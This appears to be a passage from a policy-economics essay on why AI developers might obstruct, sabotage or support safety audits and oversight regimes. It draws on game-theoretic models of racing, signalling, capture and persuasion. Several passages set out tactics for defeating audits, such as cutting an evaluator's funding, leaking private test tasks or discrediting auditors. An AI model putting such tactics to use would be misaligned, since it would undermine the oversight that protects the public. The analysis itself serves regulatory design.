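In an invented example, with amounts in units of $100 million, d is 10, c is 3, r is 15%, m is 40 and L is 20. The developer gains 13 if oversight fails and loses 6 through the fall in demand, which leaves 7. It obstructs if 20p is less than 7, which means that p, the chance of exposure, is below 35%.

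A developer that the audit would favour has a negative d. If it stood to win 10 from its rival, it would lose by obstructing even if nobody could catch it. A developer that expected to neither gain nor lose customers would not obstruct either, because the 3 it would save on compliance is less than the 6 it would lose in sales. With the same d and c, a larger company with sales of 100 would lose 15 from the fall in demand, which is more than it could gain by obstructing.

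If an evaluator quietly runs out of money or never gets useful access, the public may not notice, and demand may not fall at all. With r at zero, the developer in the example obstructs at any chance of exposure below 65%. This makes depriving a regime of money or access more attractive than discrediting it through a scandal. Legal penalties add little to the right-hand side. If the only penalty were California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation, L would be 0.01, and the developer would obstruct even if it were certain to be caught.

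The inequality assumes that the developer knows what an audit would find. Before testing starts, the developer may think it is as likely to gain 10 as to lose 10, in which case its expected d is zero and it has no reason to obstruct. It is tempted later, when it has seen a bad result and the public has not. Contracts that let a developer review an evaluator's findings before publication give it an opportunity to obstruct at that point.

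A regime can be safer when several developers want it to fail, because each would rather leave the obstruction to another. Suppose two companies are in the position described above, one company's obstruction is enough to make oversight fail, and the chance of exposure is 20%. Each gains 7 if oversight fails, whichever company causes the failure, but a company that obstructs also faces an expected penalty of 4. If they decide independently, there is an equilibrium in which each obstructs with a probability of 3/7, and the regime survives 33% of the time. With three such companies, it survives 43% of the time. The companies could avoid this free-rider problem by acting together through a trade association, or by opposing the regime openly, which carries no penalty.

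### Raising rivals' costs

Some developers may gain because oversight is expensive. In a 1983 theory about markets in general, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. A firm may support a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs more, since they will then charge more or sell less. Suppose an audit rule adds $2 a month per customer to a large developer's costs and $10 to its smaller rivals' costs. If market prices rise by $6 as a result, the large developer earns $4 more a month on each customer it keeps.

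Such a developer has a negative c in the inequality, so it wants the regime to survive. The smaller rivals have a large c, which gives them a reason to resist the regime even if their models are safe. A company's opposition to an audit rule is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something.

A developer can also gain from a rule that puts the burden on its own business customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it for one field, such as healthcare. The two share the revenue, and a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule aimed only at the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule at all.

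In a simplified version, suppose the companies split revenue equally, revenue rises by 1 for each unit of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each earns 0.1875 from safety. Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.45. The developer can add nothing, because it knows the specialist must supply the whole 0.45 to sell the product. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the developer's profit rises to 0.225, and the specialist's falls to 0.0225.

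In this example everyone obeys the law and the developer sabotages nothing, but it would still have reason to lobby for a weak rule on specialists and to resist a rule on itself. Laufer and colleagues do not model lobbying, but their result shows what a developer could gain from it.

Regulating both companies can leave both better off. In the simplified version, suppose the law requires the developer to add at least 0.5 units of safety and the final product to reach 1. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Neither would have invested that much voluntarily, because the other could have invested less and still taken half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device.

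### Why racing developers might want a common rule

A commitment device would also help developers who are competing to be first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. In their model, as the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

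When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose four firms each have a 25% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300. Each firm's expected value is 25 − 30 = −5. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and still face most of the risk, so its expected value would be nearly −30. All four therefore keep racing, though each would prefer that none did.

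A rule that halved the risk for everyone, without changing anyone's chance of winning, would raise each firm's expected payoff from −5 to 10. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where he is dean, that calls for industry-wide rules need not be public-spirited, because firms may support them to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer in this position loses if oversight fails, and that loss belongs with r × m on the right-hand side of the inequality.

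The same developer might still prefer a rule that bound only its rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that each choose between releasing a model now and testing it first. A safe model earns profits, while an unsafe one causes harm and the company pays part of the cost. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

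Take a case in which testing is perfectly reliable and the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. In each of two periods, a safe model earns 1 for a company that has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs a sole seller 1 once before it withdraws the model. If both release in the same period, they share the market and the loss equally. A company that releases first keeps 80% of the market. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these payoffs to a company, depending on what its rival does:

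| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Company releases now | 0.26 | 0.175 |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by releasing now. Both therefore release now and earn 0.175 each, although each would have earned 0.225 if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the company that releases first keeps only 70% of the market, each company tests if it expects the other to test and releases now if it expects the other to release now. If the first company keeps only 60%, both test.

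If an oversight regime enforces testing and the advantage of going first is 80%, a company that wrecked the regime would restart the race and cut its own payoff from 0.225 to 0.175. A company that faked its own test result while its rival obeyed would earn 0.26. Evenly matched rivals would therefore be more tempted to cheat on their own tests than to make the whole regime fail. Cheating might also spread, because a company that suspected its rival of cheating would expect to earn 0.175 by cheating too and only 0.09 by staying honest.

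Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem. When testing is unreliable and the models share flaws, each company may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Such a company would gain from a rule that forced its rivals to report incidents, and it might want an exemption for itself.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause does not solve either problem by itself. In the model, the right level of liability is the social harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers relative to the company's profit. If consumers gain as much as the company, the company should pay for half the harm. The right level of liability aligns the companies' joint interests with society's, but each company can still gain by rushing ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct rules based on risk, such as those in the EU's AI Act, may be necessary.

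An audit regime may do little to slow AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing through the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power goes into making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe in any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three.

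In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. A laboratory that chooses for itself accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative risk, measured as a sum of monthly hazard rates, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 points. Most of this difference arises because a laboratory that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

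Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord commits them to internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. To model what such audits could achieve, Gan raises the share of computing power that each laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

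These percentages describe scenarios. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces the assumed racing speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers the chance to 4%, but the contest explains less of the gap. The model also leaves out how well the audits work.

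Because the Accord does not address speed, rivals may have little reason to obstruct it. An audit that does not slow a company down does it little harm, and one whose results stay private cannot drive its customers to a rival, so both c and d are small. In Gan's model, a regime that limited every developer's speed would reduce risk much more, but developers would also be much more tempted to evade it. Gan finds that each laboratory would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge to slow down. If one laboratory adopted the common rule's research share alone, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry would get 27% of the risk reduction that a binding rule would bring.

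Whether companies could hold one another to a slower pace depends partly on how soon they would notice cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop their technology while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the technology gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm can hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to race if the other breaks away. But if a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. For example, if safety improves at half the maximum speed of development, six months of hidden progress can give the cheating firm a lead equal to three months of development at full speed.

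Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint never lasts when risk is low, lasts only if the delay is short enough when risk is intermediate, and lasts whatever the delay when risk is high. They suggest that an embedded evaluator who reports on unreleased models could shorten the delay, so that firms benefit from committing to let one in. Under these assumptions, a developer that excluded outside evaluators would gain secrecy but could lose its rival's restraint. An evaluator who reported only to the company being evaluated would not help, because the rival would learn nothing.

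Faster monitoring can also discourage firms from stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart development once they stop, each unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With an intermediate level of trust, both may stop early without waiting for proof. With better monitoring, a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first, so both are tempted to wait and they no longer stop early. Early stopping becomes possible again only when monitoring is fast enough for a firm that stops to expect a quick response.

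### When support for audits is a credible signal

A developer that wants a common rule will say it supports one, and so will a developer that only wants to look responsible. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. An endorsement is a credible signal only if it would burden a careless company more than a careful one.

Suppose a developer can accept or refuse a public audit. Passing brings it 10 in new business, and failing costs it 15. A careful developer that passes 90% of the time expects to gain 7.5 by accepting, while a careless one that passes 40% of the time expects to lose 5. Only the careful developer accepts, so customers can tell from a developer's choice which kind it is.

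If the developer can suppress a bad result, the careful company expects to gain 9 and the careless one 4. Both therefore accept the audit, and customers learn nothing from their acceptance. Customers still learn from a published pass, and they would also learn from silence if they knew that an audit had taken place. If they initially put the probability that the developer is careful at 0.5, a pass would raise it to 0.69 and silence would lower it to 0.14. A company that could conceal the audit as well as the result would avoid most of that drop, so announcing every audit in advance would make suppression less useful.

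General support for legislation is usually a weaker signal than accepting a particular audit. A company risks little by endorsing a bill it expects to fail or whose duties it already meets. Its support is a stronger signal if the bill would probably pass, would bind the company itself and would let outsiders publish bad results.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a similar problem between states. A state that may gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI wants to convince another state beforehand that it would not abuse that advantage, because the other state might otherwise attack first. The paper compares four kinds of costly signal, adapting models in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. Tying hands means arranging a penalty that the state suffers only if it breaks its word. The state bears a sunk cost at the outset whatever happens, and it bears instalment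 costs over time. Reducible costs also come at the outset, but the state can recover some of them later.

A developer could tie its hands by giving an outside assessor the right to publish any breach of the company's safety policy. This would be riskier for a careless company, which is more likely to commit a breach. A large donation to safety research is a sunk cost, and a careless company with plenty of money can afford one too. Giving assessors access for several years is closer to an instalment cost, and the company could still withdraw that access unless a contract prevented it.

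Competitors may distrust even a sincere warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because falling behind in the race would hurt them, both set their thresholds for action too high, and even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together. Showing only the most alarming evidence can make matters worse, because the other laboratory learns to distrust what it receives.

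Suspicion of a rival can weaken a warning enough to change what a laboratory does. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger, and that its rival's system raises the alarm 90% of the time when there is danger and 10% of the time when there is none. If the laboratory trusts its rival to report honestly, a warning raises its estimate from 20% to 69% by Bayes' rule. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival would issue a warning whatever the system showed, in order to slow the laboratory down, the same warning raises the estimate only to 30%, and a laboratory that would start a safety project at 50% does not start one.

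According to the early-warning paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. An independent evaluator might also make its warnings credible by publishing reassuring results along with alarming ones. But an obstructive developer could undermine the evaluator without tampering with any test, by persuading others that the evaluator works for a competitor. That accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove where evaluators depend on developers for fees and access.

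A visible accident would be harder to dismiss, but it might not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* argues that even a "warning shot", a disaster well short of the worst case, would barely change the race. Players would raise their estimate of the danger, but the winner would still take nearly everything, and a player that rated its own chances above its rival's would speed up. According to the paper, a warning shot would help only if it were severe enough to bring about new liability rules or a scheme for sharing the winner's gains.

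### The capture objection

Critics of regulation draw a harsher conclusion from these incentives. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. On this view, the developers that ask for rules deserve the most suspicion. The leading developers can spread the cost of compliance over the most sales, and they probably expect to do well in tests that resemble those they already run. They also employ many of the people who know how to write such tests. They would support oversight whether or not it made anyone safer, and the public cannot easily check their claims about the danger.

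The race models do not disprove this charge against the developers. A cartel would choose a rule that maximises the developers' joint profits, and Gan's benchmark leaves out consumers' benefit from faster progress. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation, meaning fewer competitors, among the measures that can improve welfare in some circumstances. If the danger from AI is small, slowing down mainly restricts supply. Gan acknowledges that a common rule raises questions of competition policy, as do the regular meetings on safety standards to which the Accord's signatories have agreed.

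Talk of obstruction can help the leading developers. A small developer that fights an expensive rule has a high c, and an observer could mistake its resistance for an attempt to hide unsafe models. If regulators came to see every opponent of a rule as a potential saboteur, established companies would gain another advantage over newcomers.

The reply holds whether or not the developers mean well. In the simplified version of Laufer and colleagues' model, both companies profit from the rule and safety doubles, so a company's gain does not show that the public loses. The opponents of a rule have interests too. A developer that fears a bad audit may make the same public argument about innovation as one that cannot afford the paperwork. If self-interest disqualified a company's view, hardly any company could join either side of the debate.

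The content of the rules a company supports is better evidence of its motive. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs is likely to favour a fixed charge for every developer, licences that are slow to obtain, and standards modelled on its own procedures. One that wants to escape a race is likely to accept limits on its own speed and outside checks on whether it keeps to them. The California and New York laws have a $500 million revenue threshold, so they do little to keep out start-ups, though they may burden a company just above the threshold more than one with twenty times its revenue.

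This test cannot always separate the motives. A developer with the safest models would support strict public tests whether it cared about safety or wanted to take customers from its rivals. Regulators would do better to ask whether the public tests measure real dangers and whether a competent newcomer could pass them at a reasonable cost.

Critics who think the danger is real but distrust the leading companies could, in theory, support open publication instead. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone having to write a standard that favoured the leaders. Gan adds that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, which would restore part of the race, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings.

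## Why regulators and customers may react differently from voters

In Hirsch and Kastellec's model of sabotage, the voter either keeps the incumbent or elects the challenger. Customers and regulators have more options. A customer who loses some confidence in an AI developer can buy less from it, and a regulator can order another test. A saboteur's gain from the same act therefore depends on who reacts to it.

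### Response curves

A response curve shows how much support an audience gives at each level of belief. For a governor, support is the chance of re-election, and it depends on how strongly voters believe the governor is capable. For a developer, support is sales or regulatory approval, and it depends on how strongly customers or regulators believe its models are safe. Suppose an audit of a developer has the same odds as the governor's testing office. Belief starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.67 if the developer passes (a 60% chance) or falls to 0.25 if it fails.

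A voter with a threshold of 0.6 gives no support when their belief is below 0.6 and full support otherwise, so the response curve is a step. Real voters have many thresholds, so vote shares change smoothly, but the candidate with the most votes gets the whole office. The step therefore comes from the election rule. An opposition party seeking more seats in a proportional parliament would face a smoother curve.

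Customers decide individually, so a developer's sales depend on how many have a threshold at or below the current belief. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sales rise in a straight line as the belief rises. If most customers are demanding, sales rise slowly at first and then quickly. For example, if the share who buy equals the square of the belief, half of customers buy when the belief reaches about 0.71. If most customers are easy to persuade, sales rise quickly at first and then more slowly. If the share who buy equals the square root of the belief, half already buy at 0.25.

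Some business customers behave more like voters. A government department awarding a single contract makes a yes-or-no choice, and so does a regulator deciding whether to grant a licence.

### When open sabotage pays

Hirsch and Kastellec analyse one voter. Extending their argument to any response curve gives a new, unpublished general rule.

As in the voter model, open sabotage by someone who knows no more than the audience leaves belief at its starting point. If the audit runs, belief moves up or down around the same average. The saboteur wants support to be low, so it compares average support after an audit with support at the starting belief. If S(b) is the support at belief b, then:

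gain from sabotage = 0.6 × S(0.67) + 0.4 × S(0.25) − S(0.5)

On a convex curve, which gets steeper as belief rises, a pass adds more support on average than a failure removes, so the saboteur gains by preventing the audit. On a concave curve, which gets flatter as belief rises, the saboteur loses by preventing it. On a straight line, sabotage makes no difference.

| Audience | Support after open sabotage | Average support if the audit runs | Saboteur's gain |
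|---|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker with a threshold of 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One decision-maker with a threshold of 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Customers with evenly spread thresholds (straight line) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mostly demanding customers (squared curve) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Mostly easily persuaded customers (square-root curve) | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |

The smooth curves produce much smaller effects than the steps. With demanding customers, the saboteur gains about a fourteenth as much as it does against a decision-maker with a threshold of 0.6, so a much smaller fine or loss of reputation would deter it.

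If most customers' thresholds cluster around one level, the curve is S-shaped, convex below the cluster and concave above it. For example, if thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, most customers do not trust the developer at the start. Sabotaging the audit then keeps support at 0.25, while letting it run would give an average of 0.40. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, most customers already trust the developer. Sabotage then keeps support at 0.75, while the audit would give an average of 0.65. A rival would therefore want to block audits of developers that most customers do not yet trust, much as an opposition party sabotages an incumbent who is slightly behind.

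A rival's gain from sabotaging an audit also depends on how much the audience would learn from it. If weak developers game the audit as in the earlier example, belief moves only to 0.53 or 0.40, and the gain with demanding customers falls from 0.042 to 0.003. The rival then has little reason to sabotage the audit.

### Partial sabotage and doubts about the auditor

The rule reverses a result in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which analyses a sender who chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly. In its main example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and convicts if the chance is at least 50%. A prosecutor who reveals everything gets a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. A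 finding of guilt then raises the judge's belief to exactly 50%, so the judge convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender should reveal everything if its payoff is convex in the audience's belief, and nothing if its payoff is concave. A saboteur benefits when support is low, so its payoff is concave where support is convex, and it should suppress information there.

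Their example also suggests that a saboteur might do better by destroying only some of the information. The governor with a threshold of 0.4 survives both open sabotage and the secret sabotage of half of all policies. But if the opposition secretly wrecks a random third of them, and voters know the rate but not which ones, policies fail 60% of the time instead of 40%. A failure then lowers voters' belief to 0.39, below the threshold, so the governor loses 60% of the time.

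But the opposition would have trouble limiting itself to a third. If voters believed it stopped there, it would gain by secretly wrecking more, and if voters expected it to do so, they would excuse the governor's failures. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can commit to an investigation in advance, and they show that a sender who cannot commit never does better than one who can. Sixty per cent is therefore an optimistic estimate for the opposition, unless something outside its control limits what it can wreck, such as having authority over only one of three testing sites.

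A rival can also weaken an audit by making people doubt the auditor. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank usually reports honestly, but sometimes a political leader dictates the report, and the firm reading it cannot tell when this happens. Suppose customers think there is a 25% chance that an AI developer dictates its auditor's verdict. A pass would then raise their belief that the developer is safe only to 0.61 instead of 0.67, while a failure would still lower it to 0.25. A safe developer would lose every customer whose threshold lies between 0.61 and 0.67, even if its auditor had been honest.

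These calculations assume that the saboteur and the audience start with the same belief. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, drop that assumption and find that the curvature rule need not hold. Suppose customers put the chance that a developer is safe at 0.5, and a rival puts it at 0.7. The rival expects the developer to pass the audit with 68% probability. On the square-root curve, it expects average support of 0.715 if the audit runs and 0.707 if it sabotages the audit. It therefore blocks the audit even though the curve is concave. If the rival instead puts the chance at 0.3 and the curve is a straight line, it expects the audit to lower support to 0.47 and lets it run. In this model, opponents who sincerely expect an oversight scheme to fail have less reason to sabotage it than opponents who expect it to work.

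### A regulator can inspect, compel and punish

A regulator who finds that someone has sabotaged a test can order another one, demand the documents or punish whoever did it. Each remedy reduces what the saboteur gains.

Suppose a regulator will approve a developer's model at a belief of 0.6, and approval would cost a rival $500 million in business. Wrecking the audit is then worth $300 million to the rival (0.6 × 500). If the regulator has a 75% chance of recovering the lost information by other means, that falls to $75 million. If the rival also has a 20% chance of being caught, a $375 million penalty would cancel the remaining gain. Exclusion from a large market could cost that much.

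A developer also reveals something by blocking its own audit. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst about a firm that withholds proof of quality, as *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) recounts. For example, three developers might be able to prove that their chances of being safe are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If all three stay silent, buyers assume the average, 0.6, for each. The best developer then gains by disclosing, after which buyers assume 0.45 for the other two. The middle one then discloses too, and buyers know that the silent one is the least safe.

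This logic fails if disclosure is expensive, if buyers don't know that proof is available, or if every developer is silent because the auditor has no money. So a developer that wants to avoid an audit without looking guilty would do better to get the auditor's budget cut than to refuse access.

Regulators often lack information they are entitled to. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that the regulator usually has to prove that a developer broke the rules, while the developer holds the evidence. Regulators may respond by demanding model weights and training details, but trade-secret protections often block these demands. Who gains from a missing test therefore depends on the burden of proof. Suppose that, without the test, a regulator remains 50% sure that a model is safe. If it may act only when it is at least 60% sure a model is unsafe, it must leave the model on the market.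 If it may approve only models it is at least 60% sure are safe, it must keep the model off the market. A developer would obstruct its own tests under the first rule and a rival's tests under the second.

Regulators may also fear blame for approving something harmful more than blame for blocking something useful, because the public sees the harm but rarely learns of the lost benefit. A regulator that weighs a harmful approval and a missed benefit equally approves a model once its belief that the model is safe reaches 0.5. If a harmful approval counts four times as much, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Passing one test raises the belief only to 0.67, and passing a second raises it to 0.8. A rival could then keep a competitor's model off the market by delaying only the second test.

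### When a regulator has to rely on lobbyists

Without test results, a regulator depends more on what companies tell it. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology, such as AI. An established company sells the existing product, and entrants hope to replace it. The companies know how good each product based on the new technology would be, but the regulator does not, and it suffers an extra penalty if it approves something harmful. The companies can make recommendations but cannot prove them, and the one with the best product takes the whole market.

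Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so each recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even with a harmful product. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from their advice. The established company would lose its current profits if the technology were approved, so it recommends approval only if it would win with a better product than it sells now. The regulator can trust that recommendation, but the established company keeps quiet about any improvement that would let an entrant displace it.

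The regulator therefore learns less as competition increases. Suppose each company's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator is so worried about harm that it prohibits the technology unless the established company recommends it. The chance of approval is 50% with one company, 37.5% with two and 19% with five, although the chance that at least one of the five products is an improvement is 97%.

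A regulator that prohibits by default blocks some useful products, whose benefits nobody sees, while one that approves by default lets through some harmful products, whose damage the public does see. In this model, a regulator that relies on the established company acts in its own interest and takes no bribes, though it may look captured. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio in the United States in the 1930s. The dominant broadcaster, RCA, told the regulator that FM would interfere with AM and with the new technology of television, and the resulting restrictions held FM back for over a decade.

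Callander and Li exclude innovations whose effects companies can demonstrate with hard evidence. A reliable evaluation of an AI model would be such evidence, so entrants could use it to convince the regulator. If Callander and Li's model applies, a leading developer has a reason to obstruct evaluations even if its own models are safe, because without evaluations the regulator must rely on what the developer says. The argument is weaker where rules already let a regulator test models itself, and where several leading developers have different interests.

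Callander and Li suggest giving the established company a temporary monopoly on the new technology, so that it has less to lose by telling the truth. In frontier AI, this would strengthen the leading developers, which critics already suspect of using safety rules to keep out competitors.

Delay can be enough for an obstructer if regulators lose power over time. An opposition party needs to suppress good news only until the election. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules would work, and an industry whose political influence grows with its revenue and workforce. On Callander's account, an AI company that delayed evaluations for a few years might leave the regulator unable to impose the rules it had learned would work. Callander recommends giving authority early to an independent agency, perhaps a new one, although an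 agency can be captured too.

### Customers who cannot see what happened

Most customers cannot check a model's safety even after using it, so they have to take it on trust. Economists call such a product a credence good. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this feature in a computer simulation of six developers and 51 groups of customers. The groups differ in how far they trust published scores and how hard it is for them to switch developer. Scores influence which developer customers choose, but their satisfaction depends on what the model can do for them. Bad publicity makes more of a developer's customers consider leaving. The simulation generates hypotheses and is not evidence about real customers.

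Customers can detect some misleading scores through everyday use. A company that buys a poor coding model will soon notice, but it may use an unsafe model for years without an accident. Sabotaging a safety audit could therefore mislead customers for much longer than sabotaging a test of ordinary skills.

Switching costs create a range of beliefs in which customers neither join nor leave a developer. Suppose a developer's existing customers leave only if belief falls below 0.4, and other customers join only if it rises above 0.6. At 0.5 nobody switches, but an audit has a 60% chance of bringing in the new customers and a 40% chance of driving away the existing ones. A start-up with 20 customers and 100 prospects would gain 52 customers on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20), while an established developer with 100 customers and 20 prospects would lose 28. The established developer's rivals would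 therefore want it to be audited, and the established developer would want to block audits of the start-up.

None of these effects depends on customers being angry with the saboteur, and they may never learn who it was. If hidden sabotage makes an audit fail and nobody suspects it, belief drops to 0.25 whatever the shape of the curve. Support falls to 0.25 on the straight line, 0.06 with demanding customers and 0.50 with easily persuaded ones. In each case the saboteur does better than if the audit had run normally, so the curvature rule applies only to sabotage that the audience can see.

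If a hidden failure lowers trust in the whole industry, a regulator can limit the damage by tracing the failure to one company. Tracing it also exposes any saboteur, so an honest developer gains from investigations that a saboteur would rather avoid.

A rival could also make a test less informative without causing anyone to fail it. Truong, Wang and colleagues show in *Strategic Evaluation* that developers have a reason to improve their models broadly if they cannot predict which tasks an evaluator will choose. Over repeated rounds, developers can learn which tasks the evaluator chooses and specialise in those. Leaking the private tasks would speed this up, and scores might rise while customers learned less from them.

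### Users and the media as informal regulators

Customers can discipline developers over time by checking their conduct and leaving those that behave badly. Several models represent this with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that have worked well for others. None of the models below includes an obstructer, but each shows what one would need to change.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators. In the basic version, a regulator is funded whenever people use AI, whether or not it enforces the rules. Enforcement costs money, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. The outcome improves if users trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. In one set of simulations, a regulator's funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, and safe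 development spreads. When enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding, regulators no longer gain by enforcing.

An obstructer could therefore defeat such a regime without any test failing. It could make enforcement more expensive, for instance by contesting every request for documents, or prevent users from telling a diligent regulator from a lax one.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often. Suppose a developer earns 10 each round a user adopts its product, safety costs it 2 a round, and there are no fines. If users always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 10 a round and a safe one 8. If users check every time and leave after one bad experience, the unsafe developer averages 1 a round over ten rounds, while the safe one still earns 8. But if checking takes too much effort, users either adopt blindly or stay away. Bashir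 and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI emerges when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do occasionally. A developer could make checking harder without falsifying anything, for example by making audit reports hard to find or compare.

Journalists can check whether AI is safe on users' behalf. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues model this in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, where users choose between paying for careful reporting and following free reporting that is no better than a coin toss. With their main figures, a developer earns 0.4 from each user and safety costs it 0.1. If every user follows the careful reporting, safety is profitable only if those reports are right more than 62.5% of the time. If safety costs 0.2, they must be right more than 75% of the time. An obstructer could push accuracy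 below the level needed by feeding journalists false stories about safe developers.

Careful reporting can also undermine itself in this model. Once it has made most products safe, users stop paying for it, unsafe products return, and the cycle starts again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.2 million starting points, and 38.6% of them ended with unsafe products that nobody used. In one pair of runs, starting with 50% of developers behaving safely led to lasting cycles, while starting with 45% led to collapse. A brief campaign of obstruction near such a boundary might therefore have lasting effects. However, simulated smaller populations in which some people tried new strategies at random regularly recovered from collapse.

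These models leave out much of what matters for frontier AI. In the media model, users suffer the harm themselves, so they have a reason to punish unsafe developers. But if an AI system helped someone attack a power grid, most of the victims might not be its customers, and satisfied customers might never leave.

### Predictions for experiments and field evidence

The first test is whether people's beliefs change when they learn that someone has openly sabotaged an audit. If belief in the audited developer falls well below where it started, people are blaming the victim, and open sabotage would work on every audience. If belief rises, they may be inferring that the saboteur had something to fear from the result.

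An experiment could vary only the form of the decision, with one group choosing whether to keep or drop a supplier and another dividing a budget among several suppliers. If the response-curve argument is right, open sabotage should have larger effects in the first group, in either direction, and in both groups it should hurt an audited developer most when few people trust the developer at the start. Researchers would need to measure support at several levels of belief, because if they didn't know the shape of the curve, they could explain almost any result afterwards.

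If a test is sabotaged, regulators with legal powers are likely to order another and investigate the saboteur. Voters and customers who learn of the sabotage are likely to do less. If regulators instead accept the missing result, the model of the voter describes them better than expected.

The easiest difference to observe in the field is timing. An opposition party's sabotage should increase before a fixed election, while a developer's obstruction should cluster around licence decisions, large contracts and the release of competing models. Leading developers can also be expected to resist audits of newcomers more than newcomers resist audits of the leaders. If newcomers fight audits of the leaders just as hard, that would suggest that cost or ideology matters more than competition for customers.

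## Experiments on how voters, officials and buyers change their minds

The sabotage models assume that people think better of an incumbent or developer after a success and worse after a failure. Researchers can test this by giving the news to one randomly chosen group and withholding it from another. Few of the relevant experiments concern AI, and the strongest evidence on voters comes from elections in Africa and Latin America.

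### Voters who learn how their politicians performed

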